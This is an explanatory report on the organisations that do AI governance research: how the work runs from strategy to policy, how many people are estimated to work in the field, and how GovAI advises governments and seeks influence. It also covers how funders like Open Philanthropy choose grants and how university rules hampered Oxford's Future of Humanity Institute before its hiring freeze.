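# Institutions for AI Governance Research: University Centres, Independent Institutes and How They Recruit, Last and Serve the Field

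## AI governance research and the organisations that house it

AI governance is the set of norms, policies, laws and institutions that shape how people develop and use artificial intelligence, and the study of them. It includes the European Union's AI Act as well as informal understandings among laboratories about when to hold back research that others could misuse. A few dozen organisations at most study the subject because their staff worry about how AI could affect humanity's very long-term future. One of the oldest, the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at the University of Oxford, opened in 2005 and closed in 2024. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) began inside FHI and left Oxford in 2021 to become an independent nonprofit. FHI and GovAI have the fullest public record of these organisations, though their own staff wrote most of it.

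### Longtermism and field-building

Longtermism is the view that effects on the far future matter greatly in deciding what to do now. A longtermist comparing a vaccine programme with a project to prevent human extinction will count all the generations who would otherwise never live as beneficiaries of the latter.

Longtermist AI governance is AI governance work motivated by concern for AI's very long-term effects. This definition follows Sam Clarke's overview for newcomers, *The longtermist AI governance landscape* (2022). One of Clarke's examples is the proposal to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons, which the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, had taken up. A longtermist may support it because a nuclear war could end civilisation, but a retired general with no opinion about the distant future may support the same proposal. Clarke agreed with a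 reader who commented that many of the outputs and institutions in the overview were not longtermist in motive, and that very few people at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) in Washington worked from that outlook, whereas FHI's staff mostly or entirely did.

An outsider can read what an institute publishes but cannot easily find out why its researchers took the job. GovAI says its central concern is the threats that general-purpose AI systems may pose to security, now and in more extreme forms later, and it also supports work on unemployment, inequality and privacy. Many people with no interest in the far future could support that agenda.

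Field-building is work meant to bring people into a field or make those already in it more effective. Examples include a fellowship that gives a newcomer three months of supervised research and a published list of open questions that helps other researchers decide where to start. Clarke described a "growth" model, in which the goal is a large body of like-minded people with the right expertise, and a "metropolis" model, in which the goal is a field with dense ties to policymakers, social scientists and machine learning researchers.

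### From strategy to implementation

Clarke arranged the work along a spectrum from foundational to applied. Strategy research means looking for high-level goals that would clearly raise the odds of a good outcome from advanced AI, and tactics research means looking for plans that would achieve those goals. Policy development means turning a plan into a recommendation that an official could act on, and advocacy means presenting it to the right official. Civil servants or company staff then handle implementation. Field-building has no clear place on the spectrum, because it adds people to do the work rather than addressing the problem directly.

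To tell the steps apart more easily, suppose someone asks whether governments should require AI developers to report their largest training runs, the long computations in which a new model learns from data.

The strategy researcher first asks whether it matters much for governments to see powerful systems coming. The answer depends partly on how progress unfolds. Clarke noted that if progress comes in jumps, only a few actors are likely to hold the most important systems, and most of the value of governance lies in influencing those actors. Early warning about them would then be very valuable. A strategy question like this can be quite narrow. Clarke warned against confusing strategy research with broad research, and advised junior researchers in particular to pick narrow questions. Strategy research can also be exploratory. For example, someone might study China's industrial policy because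 they expect it to help with several important questions, without knowing which.

Suppose the answer is that early warning is worth having. The tactics researcher then compares ways to get it, perhaps a legal duty on developers to report large training runs, a similar duty on the data centres that rent out chips, or a voluntary pledge, and settles on the first. Whoever drafts the policy has to decide how large a run counts, which agency receives the report, how soon, and who may read it. Clarke stressed that a subtle loophole can make a regulation useless. Here, if the threshold applies to each run separately, a company can split one run into two and report neither. An advocate then works out which minister to ask, and whether to ask before or after the election. Finally, a civil servant designs the reporting form and finds colleagues who can understand the answers. Insight also flows in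 the other direction. If the agency turns out to have no power over foreign subsidiaries, the tactics researcher has to reconsider the question.

Clarke called the scheme a simplification, and another reader doubted in 2022 that any idea in AI governance had yet gone all the way from strategy to implementation. Still, the scheme helps explain why the work is done in such different places. Clarke described policy work as involving less solitary thinking than research and more meetings to learn who has authority over a decision and what they want. A philosopher can do strategy research in an Oxford office, but an advocate needs to be near a legislature. CSET is near one, and by Clarke's classification it did mostly tactics research, policy development and advocacy. The exception was its mapping of the semiconductor supply chain, which counted as strategy.

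### Kinds of host

A university centre is a research group that is legally part of a university and subject to its hiring and spending rules. FHI was one, and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge is another.

A policy centre inside a university also legally belongs to the university, but its staff write primarily for officials and legislators. CSET, for example, describes itself as a policy research organisation within Georgetown University's Walsh School of Foreign Service.

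An independent institute is a nonprofit research organisation with its own legal identity, board and payroll. The main example here is GovAI, whose staff produce research and guidance for governments and companies and run fellowships and visitor programmes. They answer to a board with members from academia, philanthropy and the policy community.

A fiscally sponsored project can look like an independent institute, with its own name and website, but a charity called the fiscal sponsor legally houses it, receives its grants and employs its staff. Other projects begin as teams within an established nonprofit. METR, which tests how much advanced AI systems can do unaided, grew out of the Alignment Research Center's evaluation work. The team announced in September 2023 that it would become a separate organisation, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating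 frontier AI systems?* A group may also be housed in one institution while another manages some of its spending. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a nonprofit, manages research expenses for 26 research groups, according to *AI safety ecosystem research notes* (2026).

A government institute, such as Britain's AI Security Institute, is part of the state and publicly funded. A company team works for an AI developer, as the governance staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind do, and outsiders know little about the size of such teams. In March 2026 the columnist Parmy Olson asked the business intelligence firm Glass.ai to look into safety staffing at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. In Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?* she reported that the four companies had 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees. The search covered all safety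 work, of which governance is a small part. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic said the figures were too low and declined to supply others.

Not every country has all of these. China's 2016 Charity Law obliges charities to register, disclose their finances and accept government supervision, and places charity work under the leadership of the Communist Party. ChinaTalk's *China's AI Safety Money Problem* (2026) names this law as the main reason that China, despite its hundreds of billionaires, has no private funder of independent AI safety groups, which leaves the government to take the lead. Independent institutes therefore depend on a legal setting that Britain and the United States provide.

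### How many people do this work

Clarke guessed in 2022 that about 60 people worked in AI governance out of concern for very long-term effects. In September 2025, Stephen McAleese published an itemised list totalling 489 full-time equivalents (FTEs) at 45 organisations in non-technical AI safety, a category that includes policy, governance and advocacy. Another version of his post, *AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, gives 500 FTEs at 49 organisations.

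Clarke counted people by motive and McAleese counted them by employer, so the eightfold difference between Clarke's 60 and McAleese's 489 three years later is not a measure of the field's growth. The European AI Office is the largest entry on McAleese's list, at 50 FTEs, and its officials apply the AI Act whatever their views on the far future. Together with the British and American government institutes, it makes up 85 of the 489, more than one in six. The list also includes 20 FTEs at the protest group Pause AI and 15 each at the Ada Lovelace Institute and the AI Now Institute, which are both better known for work on AI's present effects on society. McAleese classed only 161 FTEs as "research", but put GovAI's 40 under "governance".

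Other comparisons are fairer, though none is good. Eight of the organisations that Clarke named as homes of strategy or tactics research reappear on McAleese's list, with a total of 108 FTEs. That total leaves out every institute founded since, and it includes 20 FTEs at CSET, where few people had longtermist motives to begin with. McAleese's own estimate for non-technical work in 2022 was 100. Hilton (2023), in *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?*, estimated about 400 people in all, with a 90% confidence interval from 200 to 1,000. Roughly a quarter of them worked in strategy, governance and advocacy, which is close to McAleese's figure. Hilton's three methods gave averages of 151, 100 and 81 for governance and strategy. Growth from about 100 to about 500 is therefore the better reading, though McAleese also included more organisations the second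 time.

Some readers thought the 2025 count was too high, and others thought it was too low. McAleese had put the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge at 25 FTEs, but a researcher there thought that perhaps a quarter of its work bore on the governance of the most powerful AI. McAleese replied that he had guessed the relevant fraction for each organisation and may have guessed too high. His earlier post, *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (2022), had drawn similar complaints, including one from a commenter who put CSET at well under ten safety-focused researchers. An academic argued that the 2025 count had covered only people at organisations that call themselves AI safety organisations, and so had missed researchers elsewhere, notably in Chinese institutes and in American "responsible AI" programmes. The academic expected the undercounting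 to outweigh the overcounting.

McAleese's method cannot settle the argument. He looked at team pages, LinkedIn and each organisation's output, and then made what he called an intuitive guess. At least one entry seems plainly wrong. He gave ten FTEs to the China AI Safety and Development Association, which *AI safety ecosystem research notes* describes as a network of existing institutions with no staff. His growth curves are weaker than his total because he assumed that every organisation had its present size from the day it opened, which inflates the early years. He conceded this when a reader who had been around in 2015 said that his figure for technical research in that year was far too high. The count is good evidence that several hundred people now work on AI policy, governance and advocacy with some connection to safety, but it is little help in estimating how many of them Clarke would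 have included.

A better count may be coming. In the spring of 2026 MATS, a programme that trains new AI safety researchers, paid a contractor to find every organisation in the field and estimate its headcount and spending. The contractor, who wrote *AI safety ecosystem research notes*, expected MATS to publish a report later in the year, but as of early December none appears to be public. According to the notes, the count is difficult because some people hold posts at several organisations, contractors appear on no staff list, and it is unclear what share of a body like the Berkeley initiative, which also supports work on other risks, belongs to AI. The one widely quoted figure from 2026 is much broader in scope. *How AI could create the world's biggest problems* (Qureshi, 2026) put the number of people focused on the most important challenges from AI at "only a few thousand", including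 technical researchers.

Any count from that spring may soon be out of date. In July 2026, Leicht wrote in *The Flood* that employees of AI companies would soon have fortunes to give away as their firms went public, and that Washington had only a handful of AI safety advocacy organisations ready to receive the money.

### Timeline

- 2005: FHI opens at Oxford.
- 2012: Academics found CSER at Cambridge.
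- 2016: The Global Politics of AI Research Group, the first forerunner of GovAI, starts at Yale.
- 2017: The Governance of AI Program, its second forerunner, starts at Oxford.
- 2018: Allan Dafoe, then an associate professor at Oxford, founds GovAI as part of FHI and publishes its first research agenda.
- 2019: CSET opens at Georgetown with $55 million over five years from the foundation Open Philanthropy.
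- 2021: GovAI leaves Oxford and becomes an independent nonprofit.
- 2022: The cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapses in November, and the FTX Future Fund, a new source of grants for the field, goes with it.
- 2023: The British and American governments set up AI safety institutes.
- 2024: FHI closes in April. The European AI Office begins work.
- 2025: The British institute becomes the AI Security Institute and the American one the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In November Open Philanthropy renames itself Coefficient Giving.
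- 2026: GovAI, now counting ten years from the Yale group, plans a larger presence in Washington and training for careers outside research and policy.

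## What these organisations do for the field

An institute that studies AI governance can only matter through other people's decisions, because it neither passes laws nor builds AI systems. *AI Governance* (Dafoe, 2020), written while GovAI was still part of Oxford, describes how this might work. Research produces what Dafoe called assets, which later help a head of state, general, chief executive or AI researcher to make an important decision well. These assets include technical solutions and advisers whom the decision-maker already trusts.

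### Products, people and the metropolis

Dafoe used the term "product model" for the view that research is valuable because it yields written answers to specific questions. The example was work on a COVID-19 vaccine, where everyone could foresee what a successful result would do. Dafoe thought researchers had their own reasons to encourage this view, since funders like a concrete story about results and academic careers depend heavily on publications.

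The models in Dafoe's essay suggest rather different kinds of institute, though the essay contains no plans for one. A director who followed the product model would choose questions that an official or company needs answered, hire people who already know the subject, and pay for editors who can get the answer read. The director would judge the work by whether anyone used the answer, and the institute could reasonably close once someone had.

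On the field-building model, research is valuable mostly because it makes researchers more competent, gives authority to people with thoughtful views, and helps the field take in, train and place juniors. Dafoe guessed that about 80% of the value of AI governance research came from assets other than the written product. For technical AI safety, he guessed that the written product's share was higher but still below half. A director who believed this would admit more juniors than the institute's own research needs, which is roughly what GovAI does with its seasonal fellowship, and would count it as a success if a good researcher left for a ministry.

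The two designs overlap more than this suggests, because Dafoe thought that aiming for good research might still be the best way to build the field. Governments similarly award basic science grants on the merits of the research, but they fund it in large part to get trained people and new industries.

Dafoe gave no calculation for the 80% and, as head of a young institute, had an interest in funders believing it. The estimate is also hard to test, since an institute whose papers go unread can still claim that its researchers are preparing for later work. Dafoe did say that the product model fits better as a problem becomes clearer and more urgent and demands a written solution. Parts of the field have since changed in this way, so by Dafoe's own reasoning the 80% should now be lower. For example, GovAI's plans for 2026 include research on how companies can comply with new laws in the European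 Union, California and New York, which compliance officers will value more for its answers than for how it develops the researchers.

The "metropolis" that Clarke contrasted with the growth model comes from Dafoe's essay, where it described what the whole community should be, a well-connected hub rather than an isolated "Island". How broad the community needs to be depends on where the danger lies. If one laboratory may soon build a system far more intelligent than any human, it makes sense to concentrate on that laboratory, and a small group of specialists might be enough. But AI may also resemble the combustion engine, which brought urban sprawl, strategic bombers and climate change without any one person being at fault. Someone who wants to know whether AI analysis of satellite images could tempt a country into a nuclear first strike needs colleagues who understand deterrence. Since nobody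 knew which picture was right, Dafoe wanted a field that could cope with either. Dafoe argued again for a wide scope in a later handbook chapter (Dafoe 2022, in *AI Governance*).

A single institute could follow the metropolis model by offering visiting posts, running joint projects with other departments, and choosing an office that officials can reach in their lunch hour. Dafoe acknowledged that the model makes it harder to decide what to work on, because it gives some weight to almost every area of social science.

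### Choosing questions and answering them

Institutes set research agendas that others can draw on. This takes people who know both AI and government well enough to notice what nobody has asked. GovAI researchers, for example, contributed to *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, a catalogue of technical questions that hinder good policy. An agenda fails if nobody else takes it up, or if every group writes its own. *Advanced AI Governance*, a 2023 literature review, found that the field's various research programmes were still unclear to both its members and outsiders.

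Answering the questions takes data, expert judgement and months of work. GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) describes a study in which Luca Righetti asked what AI companies' tests of biological capabilities imply about the risk of an attack. Righetti's model combined historical cases, expert estimates and the record of comparable events. If AI raised the share of science and engineering graduates who could synthesise a pathogen as complex as influenza by ten percentage points, and also helped them plan an attack, the yearly chance that a lone attacker causes an epidemic might rise from 0.15% to 1.0%. Righetti estimated that this would add 12,000 expected deaths a year, which implies about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic. Six subject experts and five people with strong forecasting records reviewed the study and reached similar middle estimates, with wide uncertainty. The numbers may be wrong,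 but a company deciding when to add safeguards can see which ones it disagrees with.

Analysis can go out of date before anyone acts on it. In another 2025 project, GovAI researchers and outside collaborators asked experts when language models would reach certain biological capabilities. The models had already passed thresholds that the experts did not expect them to reach until after 2030.

### Advising governments and companies

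To give advice, an organisation needs existing research to draw on and someone who wants the advice. The advice may be a memo, a comment on a draft or, occasionally, part of the final text.

GovAI's work on the EU code of practice for general-purpose AI is an example of the last of these. The AI Act places duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose what the law calls systemic risk, and the code explains how they can meet those duties. Markus Anderljung, GovAI's director of policy and research, became a vice-chair in the drafting of the code in 2024, according to GovAI's *Annual Report 2024* (2025). Other staff gave expert opinions on the scope of the Act through the Commission's Joint Research Centre. A vice-chair is much closer to the decision than a researcher whose paper officials may not read. But GovAI does not say which provisions Anderljung changed.

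The effects of advice to AI companies are harder to trace. At the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, leading developers promised to publish safety frameworks, which define how much risk from a model is too much and how the company will stay below that level. GovAI published a rubric for grading the frameworks and gave some of the companies feedback on theirs. In 2025 its researchers criticised approaches that let a company relax its safeguards because a competitor has released a model. GovAI has not named the companies it advised or said what they changed. Such advice can fail if a company ignores it and still gets credit for having asked. Advising companies may also create a conflict of interest for an institute that grades them.

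Outsiders can most easily check the advice that institutes submit in public. In 2024 GovAI researchers commented on two drafts from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, one of them on how developers should manage the risk of misuse. Anyone can compare the draft, the comment and the final version. A matching change would not prove that the comment caused it, because other people may have asked for the same thing, but the absence of one would suggest that the comment had little effect.

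### Lending staff

In a secondment, an institute temporarily lends a researcher to a government or international body. The host gains someone who can do the work as well as recommend it, and the researcher may return with a better understanding of how the host operates.

GovAI began lending people to Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology in 2023, while the government was setting up its AI Safety Institute and preparing the first global AI safety summit. In 2024 some staff also spent time at the institute. Two more supported the Strategic Foresight Unit of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, from 2024 into 2025. Some of these postings were part-time, and GovAI presented them partly as a way for its research scholars to gain policy experience.

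GovAI's annual reports do not record how many people went to British departments or what they worked on there, so it is hard to judge whether a secondment was useful. The host department may give the visitor routine work, or come to rely on borrowed experts and never hire its own. If the visitor stays permanently, the institute loses a researcher, though on Dafoe's field-building model the field may be better off.

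### Bringing people together

To bring people together, an organisation needs enough standing that they accept its invitations. In November 2024 GovAI and the British institute held a conference on safety frameworks for 100 representatives of companies, universities and civil society, with presentations on 51 papers. Other meetings are small and private. In September 2025 GovAI and the British Foreign Policy Group invited 10 to 15 experts to discuss, among other things, whether Britain could mediate between the United States and China. They met under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants use what they hear but not reveal who said it.

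When a meeting fails, it is usually because everyone there already knows everyone else. In November 2025 GovAI marked two years since the first summit with an event whose speakers included the minister for AI, the prime minister's AI adviser and Nitarshan Rajkumar of Anthropic. It may well have been useful, but Rajkumar had co-written a paper with GovAI's staff that came out in January that year, and people at that level in London have other chances to meet. One former GovAI research scholar set up an organisation to run dialogues between American and Chinese researchers, which are a better example of bringing together people who would otherwise not meet.

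### Keeping expertise ready

An institute may have to pay people for years before anyone wants their advice. Dafoe's example is the attempt to put atomic weapons under international control after the Second World War. H. G. Wells had imagined atomic bombs in 1913, which helped the physicist Leo Szilard foresee the need for global control. But the outcome in 1945 and 1946 depended on espionage, bargaining over Eastern Europe, and the individuals involved. The most serious plan, the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, owed a lot to the technical brilliance of Vannevar Bush and Robert Oppenheimer. General Leslie Groves nearly stopped it, and in Dafoe's view Bernard Baruch then distorted it and argued for it badly.

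Dafoe concluded that a plan for controlling AI written many years in advance is almost certain to fail. Someone who has tried to write one is still better prepared to write the next, but this only helps if people in power include them in their discussions.

GovAI's director, Ben Garfinkel, wrote in its *Annual Report 2023 + Q1 2024* (2024) that the institute had spent years preparing for the moment that came in 2023, seven years after its work began. That year, staff wrote memos for British officials, published their view of what the UK AI Safety Summit should achieve, and spoke at the summit. This is decent evidence that GovAI was ready, but it doesn't show whether British policy improved as a result.

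The expertise an institute holds in reserve can turn out to be in the wrong subject. GovAI hired its first staff researcher on the automation of work only around 2023, and by 2026 the economics of AI was one of its main areas. The experts may also have left by the time they are needed. Dafoe, GovAI's founder, now works at Google DeepMind, as 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, noted when it interviewed him. Although GovAI lost him, someone who has thought about these problems for a decade now works at a company whose decisions matter.

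### What would show influence

Institutes tend to report citations of their work, consultations and decisions they changed together. Only the last is the kind of influence funders care about, and institutes can rarely show it.

The best-documented example comes from nuclear policy. Muehlhauser used it in *Our AI Governance Grantmaking So Far* (2020) to explain what Open Philanthropy hoped to achieve. In 1991, as the Soviet Union with its 27,000 nuclear weapons was breaking up, the Carnegie and MacArthur foundations funded a task force on proliferation. Ash Carter and others wrote a report for it on the fate of the arsenal, and Carnegie's president arranged for them to present their findings to Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar. Nunn later called the report's effect on him and other senators "astounding". Carter helped draft the Nunn-Lugar Act, under which the United States paid to secure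 and dismantle the weapons. By 2013 the programme had disposed of more than 7,600 warheads.

In this case, a decision-maker publicly said that the research had influenced him, and its lead author helped to write the law. Yet Carter later recalled that the senators and their staff had already been working on a similar scheme. The report may have helped the law pass sooner, improved it or won it more support without being the reason it exists.

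Nothing in GovAI's public record comes close to this. GovAI noted in its 2023 report that *Frontier AI Regulation*, which several of its researchers helped to write, was cited in testimony to both houses of Congress and in the interim International AI Safety Report, an assessment of the evidence on AI risks. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio gave the Senate testimony and chaired the safety report, so two of the three citations involve the same person. Garfinkel and a colleague, Sam Manning, later helped to write the full report, published in 2025. Helping to write a report that governments read is a real contribution, and probably a more valuable one than being cited in it. But when the same few dozen experts write the papers, the testimony and the international assessment, their citations of one another are weak evidence that anyone else has changed their mind.

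Another of GovAI's examples from 2023 is a paper in which its researchers proposed that companies renting out computing power should check who their customers are, much as banks do. GovAI added that the US government was exploring such measures, and linked to an executive order on malicious cyber activity. That order was published in January 2021, more than two years before the paper. GovAI did not claim credit for the idea, though a hurried reader might give it some. Its researchers may still have helped officials apply the idea to AI, and in 2024 they wrote further advice on foreign access to restricted chips through rented computing. GovAI cites no official's account of who persuaded whom, which would be needed to establish that its researchers made a difference.

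The EU code is GovAI's strongest case because a GovAI staff member had a formal role in drafting it. Comparing the successive drafts with GovAI's earlier papers, and then interviewing the other drafters, could strengthen that case.

People who work in policy often reply that the most important influence is invisible. In *lukeprog's quick takes*, Muehlhauser credited progress to people who had worked mostly behind the scenes for years, and described public argument as only a small part of the work. That is believable, since officials rarely like to say publicly that an outsider changed their mind, but an institute with no influence could also claim that its influence is invisible.

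### Why good grants were hard to find

Judging an institute's effect is harder still if nobody knows which effects would be good. Luke Muehlhauser, who leads AI governance grantmaking at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), thought in 2020 that this lack of strategic clarity was one of the main difficulties in his work, because strategy research had not yet settled which goals were worth pursuing. Tighter regulation in the United States and Europe might reduce the risk of catastrophe, or it might shift development to countries with lower standards. Faster progress might make international politics friendlier through economic growth, or it might leave too little time to prepare.

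Muehlhauser called this "sign uncertainty" because the funder does not know whether success would have a positive or negative value. He gave the example of a $1 million grant with a 40% chance of producing 100 units of benefit and a 60% chance of doing nothing. Its expected value is 40 units, or one unit for every $25,000. If there is also a 20% chance of doing 100 units of harm, and so only a 40% chance of no effect, the expected value falls to 20 units, or one for every $50,000. A funder with a fixed standard for what a dollar should achieve will then reject many projects that are likely to meet their own goals.

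There was also a shortage of people. Muehlhauser observed that relatively few of those working on AI governance shared Open Philanthropy's focus on AI that could change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. This shortage and the uncertainty about which goals to pursue made each other worse. A funder that knows its goals can pay any competent think tank to pursue them, whatever the staff believe about the far future, but a funder that doesn't needs people who share its concerns to work them out. Open Philanthropy therefore funded both research into which goals to pursue and field-building, and it named GovAI as a grantee for both. Dafoe's advice to invest in people while the problem is unclear suited a funder in this position well.

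By 2025 the funder had more definite views. In *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, Berger and Oehlsen wrote that substantial uncertainty and expert disagreement remained, but they listed work they found valuable, such as testing models for dangerous capabilities and proposals to require safety practices of large developers. In May 2026 Coefficient Giving gave a different account of what was holding it back in a recruitment post, *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*. It expected to give away about $1 billion for AI work that year from its main donor alone. It could name dozens of projects that ought to exist, including a credible scorecard for AI companies and more specialised outside auditors, but it lacked founders to run them and staff to find the founders. In *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects*, the head of its AI governance team explained that seeking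 out founders takes far more staff time than answering applications.

The blogger Scott Alexander was sceptical and asked why Coefficient Giving, if it had money to spare, had not simply given it to five established groups, including METR, that he thought could use an extra $10 million well. The reply was that some groups wanted to depend less on Coefficient Giving, some further spending would fall below its standard, and it had too few staff to reassess every grantee every few months. Most of the new staff time on governance would probably go into strategy and searching for founders.

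So Muehlhauser's 2020 explanation no longer accounts for most of the difficulty in spending the money. The funder says it has more projects it wants to support than people to set them up, though it wrote this to attract applicants. The questions of 2020 may still be unanswered, since an auditor or a company scorecard looks useful whether faster progress turns out to be good or bad, and a funder can support both without deciding which. Coefficient Giving told applicants for its governance grants that its own staff still disagreed on many points, and working out what to fund still takes up a good part of their time.

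## Inside a university: the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford

In 2018 Open Philanthropy offered FHI up to £13.3 million, but FHI was never able to spend a large part of it. This was mainly because FHI belonged to a university, though belonging to one had also made the institute possible.

The fullest account of FHI is Anders Sandberg's *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024). Sandberg joined in January 2006, stayed until it closed, and warned readers that his history was neither complete nor unbiased. The journalist Tom Ough spoke to many former staff and a few outsiders for *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* (2024), but the chair of the Faculty of Philosophy declined to comment and the university sent only a short statement. Oxford's side is therefore much less documented than FHI's.

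### What Oxford supplied

Nick Bostrom was a postdoctoral fellow in the Faculty of Philosophy when he heard that James Martin, an IT entrepreneur who wrote about the future, was planning to fund research at Oxford. Bostrom made his case to the university's fundraising office. In 2005 Martin gave Oxford more than £70 million, and a small part paid for a few people to work at FHI for three years. FHI would probably have struggled to find the money elsewhere. As Sandberg pointed out, academic funders like research with prestige, a track record, a clear target and a home discipline, and FHI began with none of these.

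Martin's money reached FHI through what is now the Oxford Martin School, which supports research across the university's faculties. The School's other institutes worked on more specific topics, and FHI's job was to look for long-term problems that cut across them. Ian Goldin, who ran the School, expected researchers to explain how their work could make a difference, and the School helped those who could with policy outreach abroad. FHI also had an ally in the Oxford Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics, with which it shared offices for years. The term "practical ethics" was broad enough to cover the future of humanity, so a philosophy faculty could house researchers who did little conventional philosophy.

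The value of Oxford's name is harder to assess. By Sandberg's account, many of FHI's topics once drew sneers, and Bostrom joked in a 2018 poem that the staff's superhero costumes blended in with the scholarly gowns. An Oxford post also let Bostrom bring outsiders into academic publishing. Ough's *The Misfit Prodigy* (2025) recounts how Bostrom wrote a paper with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer on the dangers of AI who had until then worked outside universities. Bostrom also briefed a United Nations committee in 2015, but he had written a bestseller by then, and nobody can say how much of the invitation he owed to Oxford. The best evidence that the name mattered is that FHI's staff were reluctant to give it up even after their relations with the faculty had broken down.

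Oxford also gave FHI access to students. In 2018 FHI began funding doctoral students whose work was close to its own, drawing them from law, engineering, computer science, clinical medicine and zoology. An institute outside the university could have offered the same scholarships, but it would have had to find the students without having their supervisors as colleagues. FHI also attracted visitors, including Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, who spoke at FHI's first conference on AI in January 2011, when the company was new.

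### From three researchers to about forty

For its first few years, FHI had three salaried researchers besides Bostrom. They did not have to teach, but they had to produce work that other academics would recognise. Between November 2005 and July 2007, FHI produced 40 journal papers, 43 articles and book chapters, and five books. Sandberg conceded that some of this was research done to satisfy a grant. The European Union funded one early project, on the ethics of improving human abilities, from 2006 to 2008. The team delivered what it had promised while trying to keep time free for the questions it cared about more. Hiring involved similar compromises, because faculty members from outside FHI sat on its appointment panels and had to be able to understand a candidate's work.

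FHI's research focus changed before the institute grew. In 2008 FHI held a conference on global catastrophic risks, and Bostrom co-edited a book on them. In 2009 he started a book of his own on threats to human existence, but the chapter on AI kept growing until it became *Superintelligence*, published in 2014. FHI hired its first two technical AI safety researchers while he was writing it.

FHI received more money after the book's success. Dafoe arrived in 2017 to set up the Governance of AI Program, which became FHI's largest team and later became GovAI. Other staff started groups on biosecurity and on the ethics of population size, and had a good deal of freedom in running them. Just before the pandemic, FHI had about 40 staff, as well as interns, summer fellows and visitors, and was fitting desks wherever it could. By then it was larger than the faculty it belonged to, according to Ough,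 and most of its researchers were not philosophers.

### Why a centre with money may be unable to spend it

Because FHI was legally part of Oxford, the university received its grants and employed its researchers. Bostrom could not make a binding offer by himself. Someone acting for Oxford must have signed FHI's contracts, though neither Sandberg nor Ough says which official did.

When a donor offered FHI money for new researchers, the university first had to accept the gift, which then went into an account within the Faculty of Philosophy. The new posts had to fit Oxford's pay scales, whatever the donor was willing to pay. A panel that included people from outside FHI interviewed the candidates. Sandberg found it nearly impossible to arrange a senior post for someone whose discipline belonged to another faculty, such as an economist or a biologist. He also thought that the preference for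 people with conventional academic careers had in practice stopped FHI from hiring some candidates from under-represented groups.

It took 308 emails to get one small grant paid into FHI's account in the faculty, after the funder and the university had both approved it. One of FHI's administrators invented a joke unit, the "Oxford", for the work of reading and writing that many emails. At five minutes an email, this comes to more than three working days. The effort had little to do with the size of the grant, so small grants were hardly worth having. Sandberg does not give the date, the amount or the reason for the delay, and other grants may have gone more smoothly.

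The 2018 grant was far larger, but mainly for hiring people. The Oxford Martin School (2018) announced it as a donation of "up to" £13.3 million, with £6 million committed at the start and more set aside for recruitment. It was the largest donation in the history of the Faculty of Philosophy. The funder's record, Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute*, lists a maximum of £13,428,434 over three years, with $12,250,810 committed and the rest conditional on successful hiring. The largest parts were for a training programme for early-career researchers and for keeping and attracting staff in biosecurity and AI governance.

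FHI therefore needed the faculty's help to appoint people before it could turn most of this money into research. Sandberg blamed the unspent money on the faculty's limited capacity to handle hiring and on the freeze that followed. Slow hiring also held back some of the funding, because Open Philanthropy would release the last part only as FHI filled its posts. At the exchange rates of those years, $12.25 million was worth between £9 million and £10 million, so £3 million to £4 million of the headline figure was apparently never committed. There is no public record of how much of the remainder sat in Oxford's accounts or what became of it.

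The harm extended beyond FHI. Jan Kulveit, a researcher there, led a project that forecast the course of COVID-19 during the first wave, and he wanted to extend it to cover the whole world and warn of a second wave. A philanthropic funder offered to pay. The university would have found the grant too hard to process, partly because Kulveit meant to hire outside software engineers, and the extension never happened. Approving the grant late would have been about as bad as refusing it, because a forecast of the second wave is of little use once the wave has arrived.

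Funders could partly bypass the faculty. Open Philanthropy gave $400,000 for FHI's administration through Effective Ventures Foundation UK, a charity outside the university. The grant could pay for help with paperwork, but the faculty still had to do its own share.

Universities have reasons for such rules. Oxford is responsible for what its employees do, including those who travel without filling in a risk assessment, as some of FHI's staff did. It also cannot easily dismiss people, so it has reason to hire carefully. Even a careful faculty's administrators would have struggled to support a group that had outgrown the faculty and did things philosophers rarely do, such as working with a reinsurance company.

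### The freeze and the closure

In 2019 some of the staff listed threats to FHI's survival in a shared document, which seems to have had no effect. Many contributors suggested some version of "administrative headwinds", one of them told Ough.

In late 2020 FHI lost permission to hire staff, take on new research scholars or raise money. Sandberg wrote that the faculty imposed this freeze, while Ough attributed the hiring freeze to the university. FHI still negotiated occasional appointments, and Open Philanthropy lists a $3.1 million award in 2021 for FHI's research scholars programmes, paid through the university. Either Oxford made an exception for this award or the two sides had agreed on it before the freeze.

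A hiring freeze does more damage to a centre like FHI, where most researchers were on contracts of two or three years, than to an ordinary department, which still has its permanent professors. FHI lost its lead researchers and most of its younger ones. GovAI left in 2021, and Owen Cotton-Barratt, who had built the Research Scholars Programme, resigned that August. Tanya Singh, who had held several senior operations posts and sometimes worked 22 hours a day, left in June 2022. At that point FHI had as many staff as when she arrived in 2017. The faculty replaced her with a part-time administrator. In the same year FHI lost the ability to update its website.

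To solve these problems, the senior staff considered hiring a chief executive so that Bostrom could direct only the research, moving FHI into one of Oxford's colleges, or leaving the university. They also discussed a transfer to the physics faculty, which some of them suspected the philosophers of sabotaging, though Ough reports no evidence of this. FHI asked Open Philanthropy to press the vice-chancellor for more autonomy. Staff told Ough that the request was badly received, which is unsurprising because it used a donor's influence to bypass the faculty.

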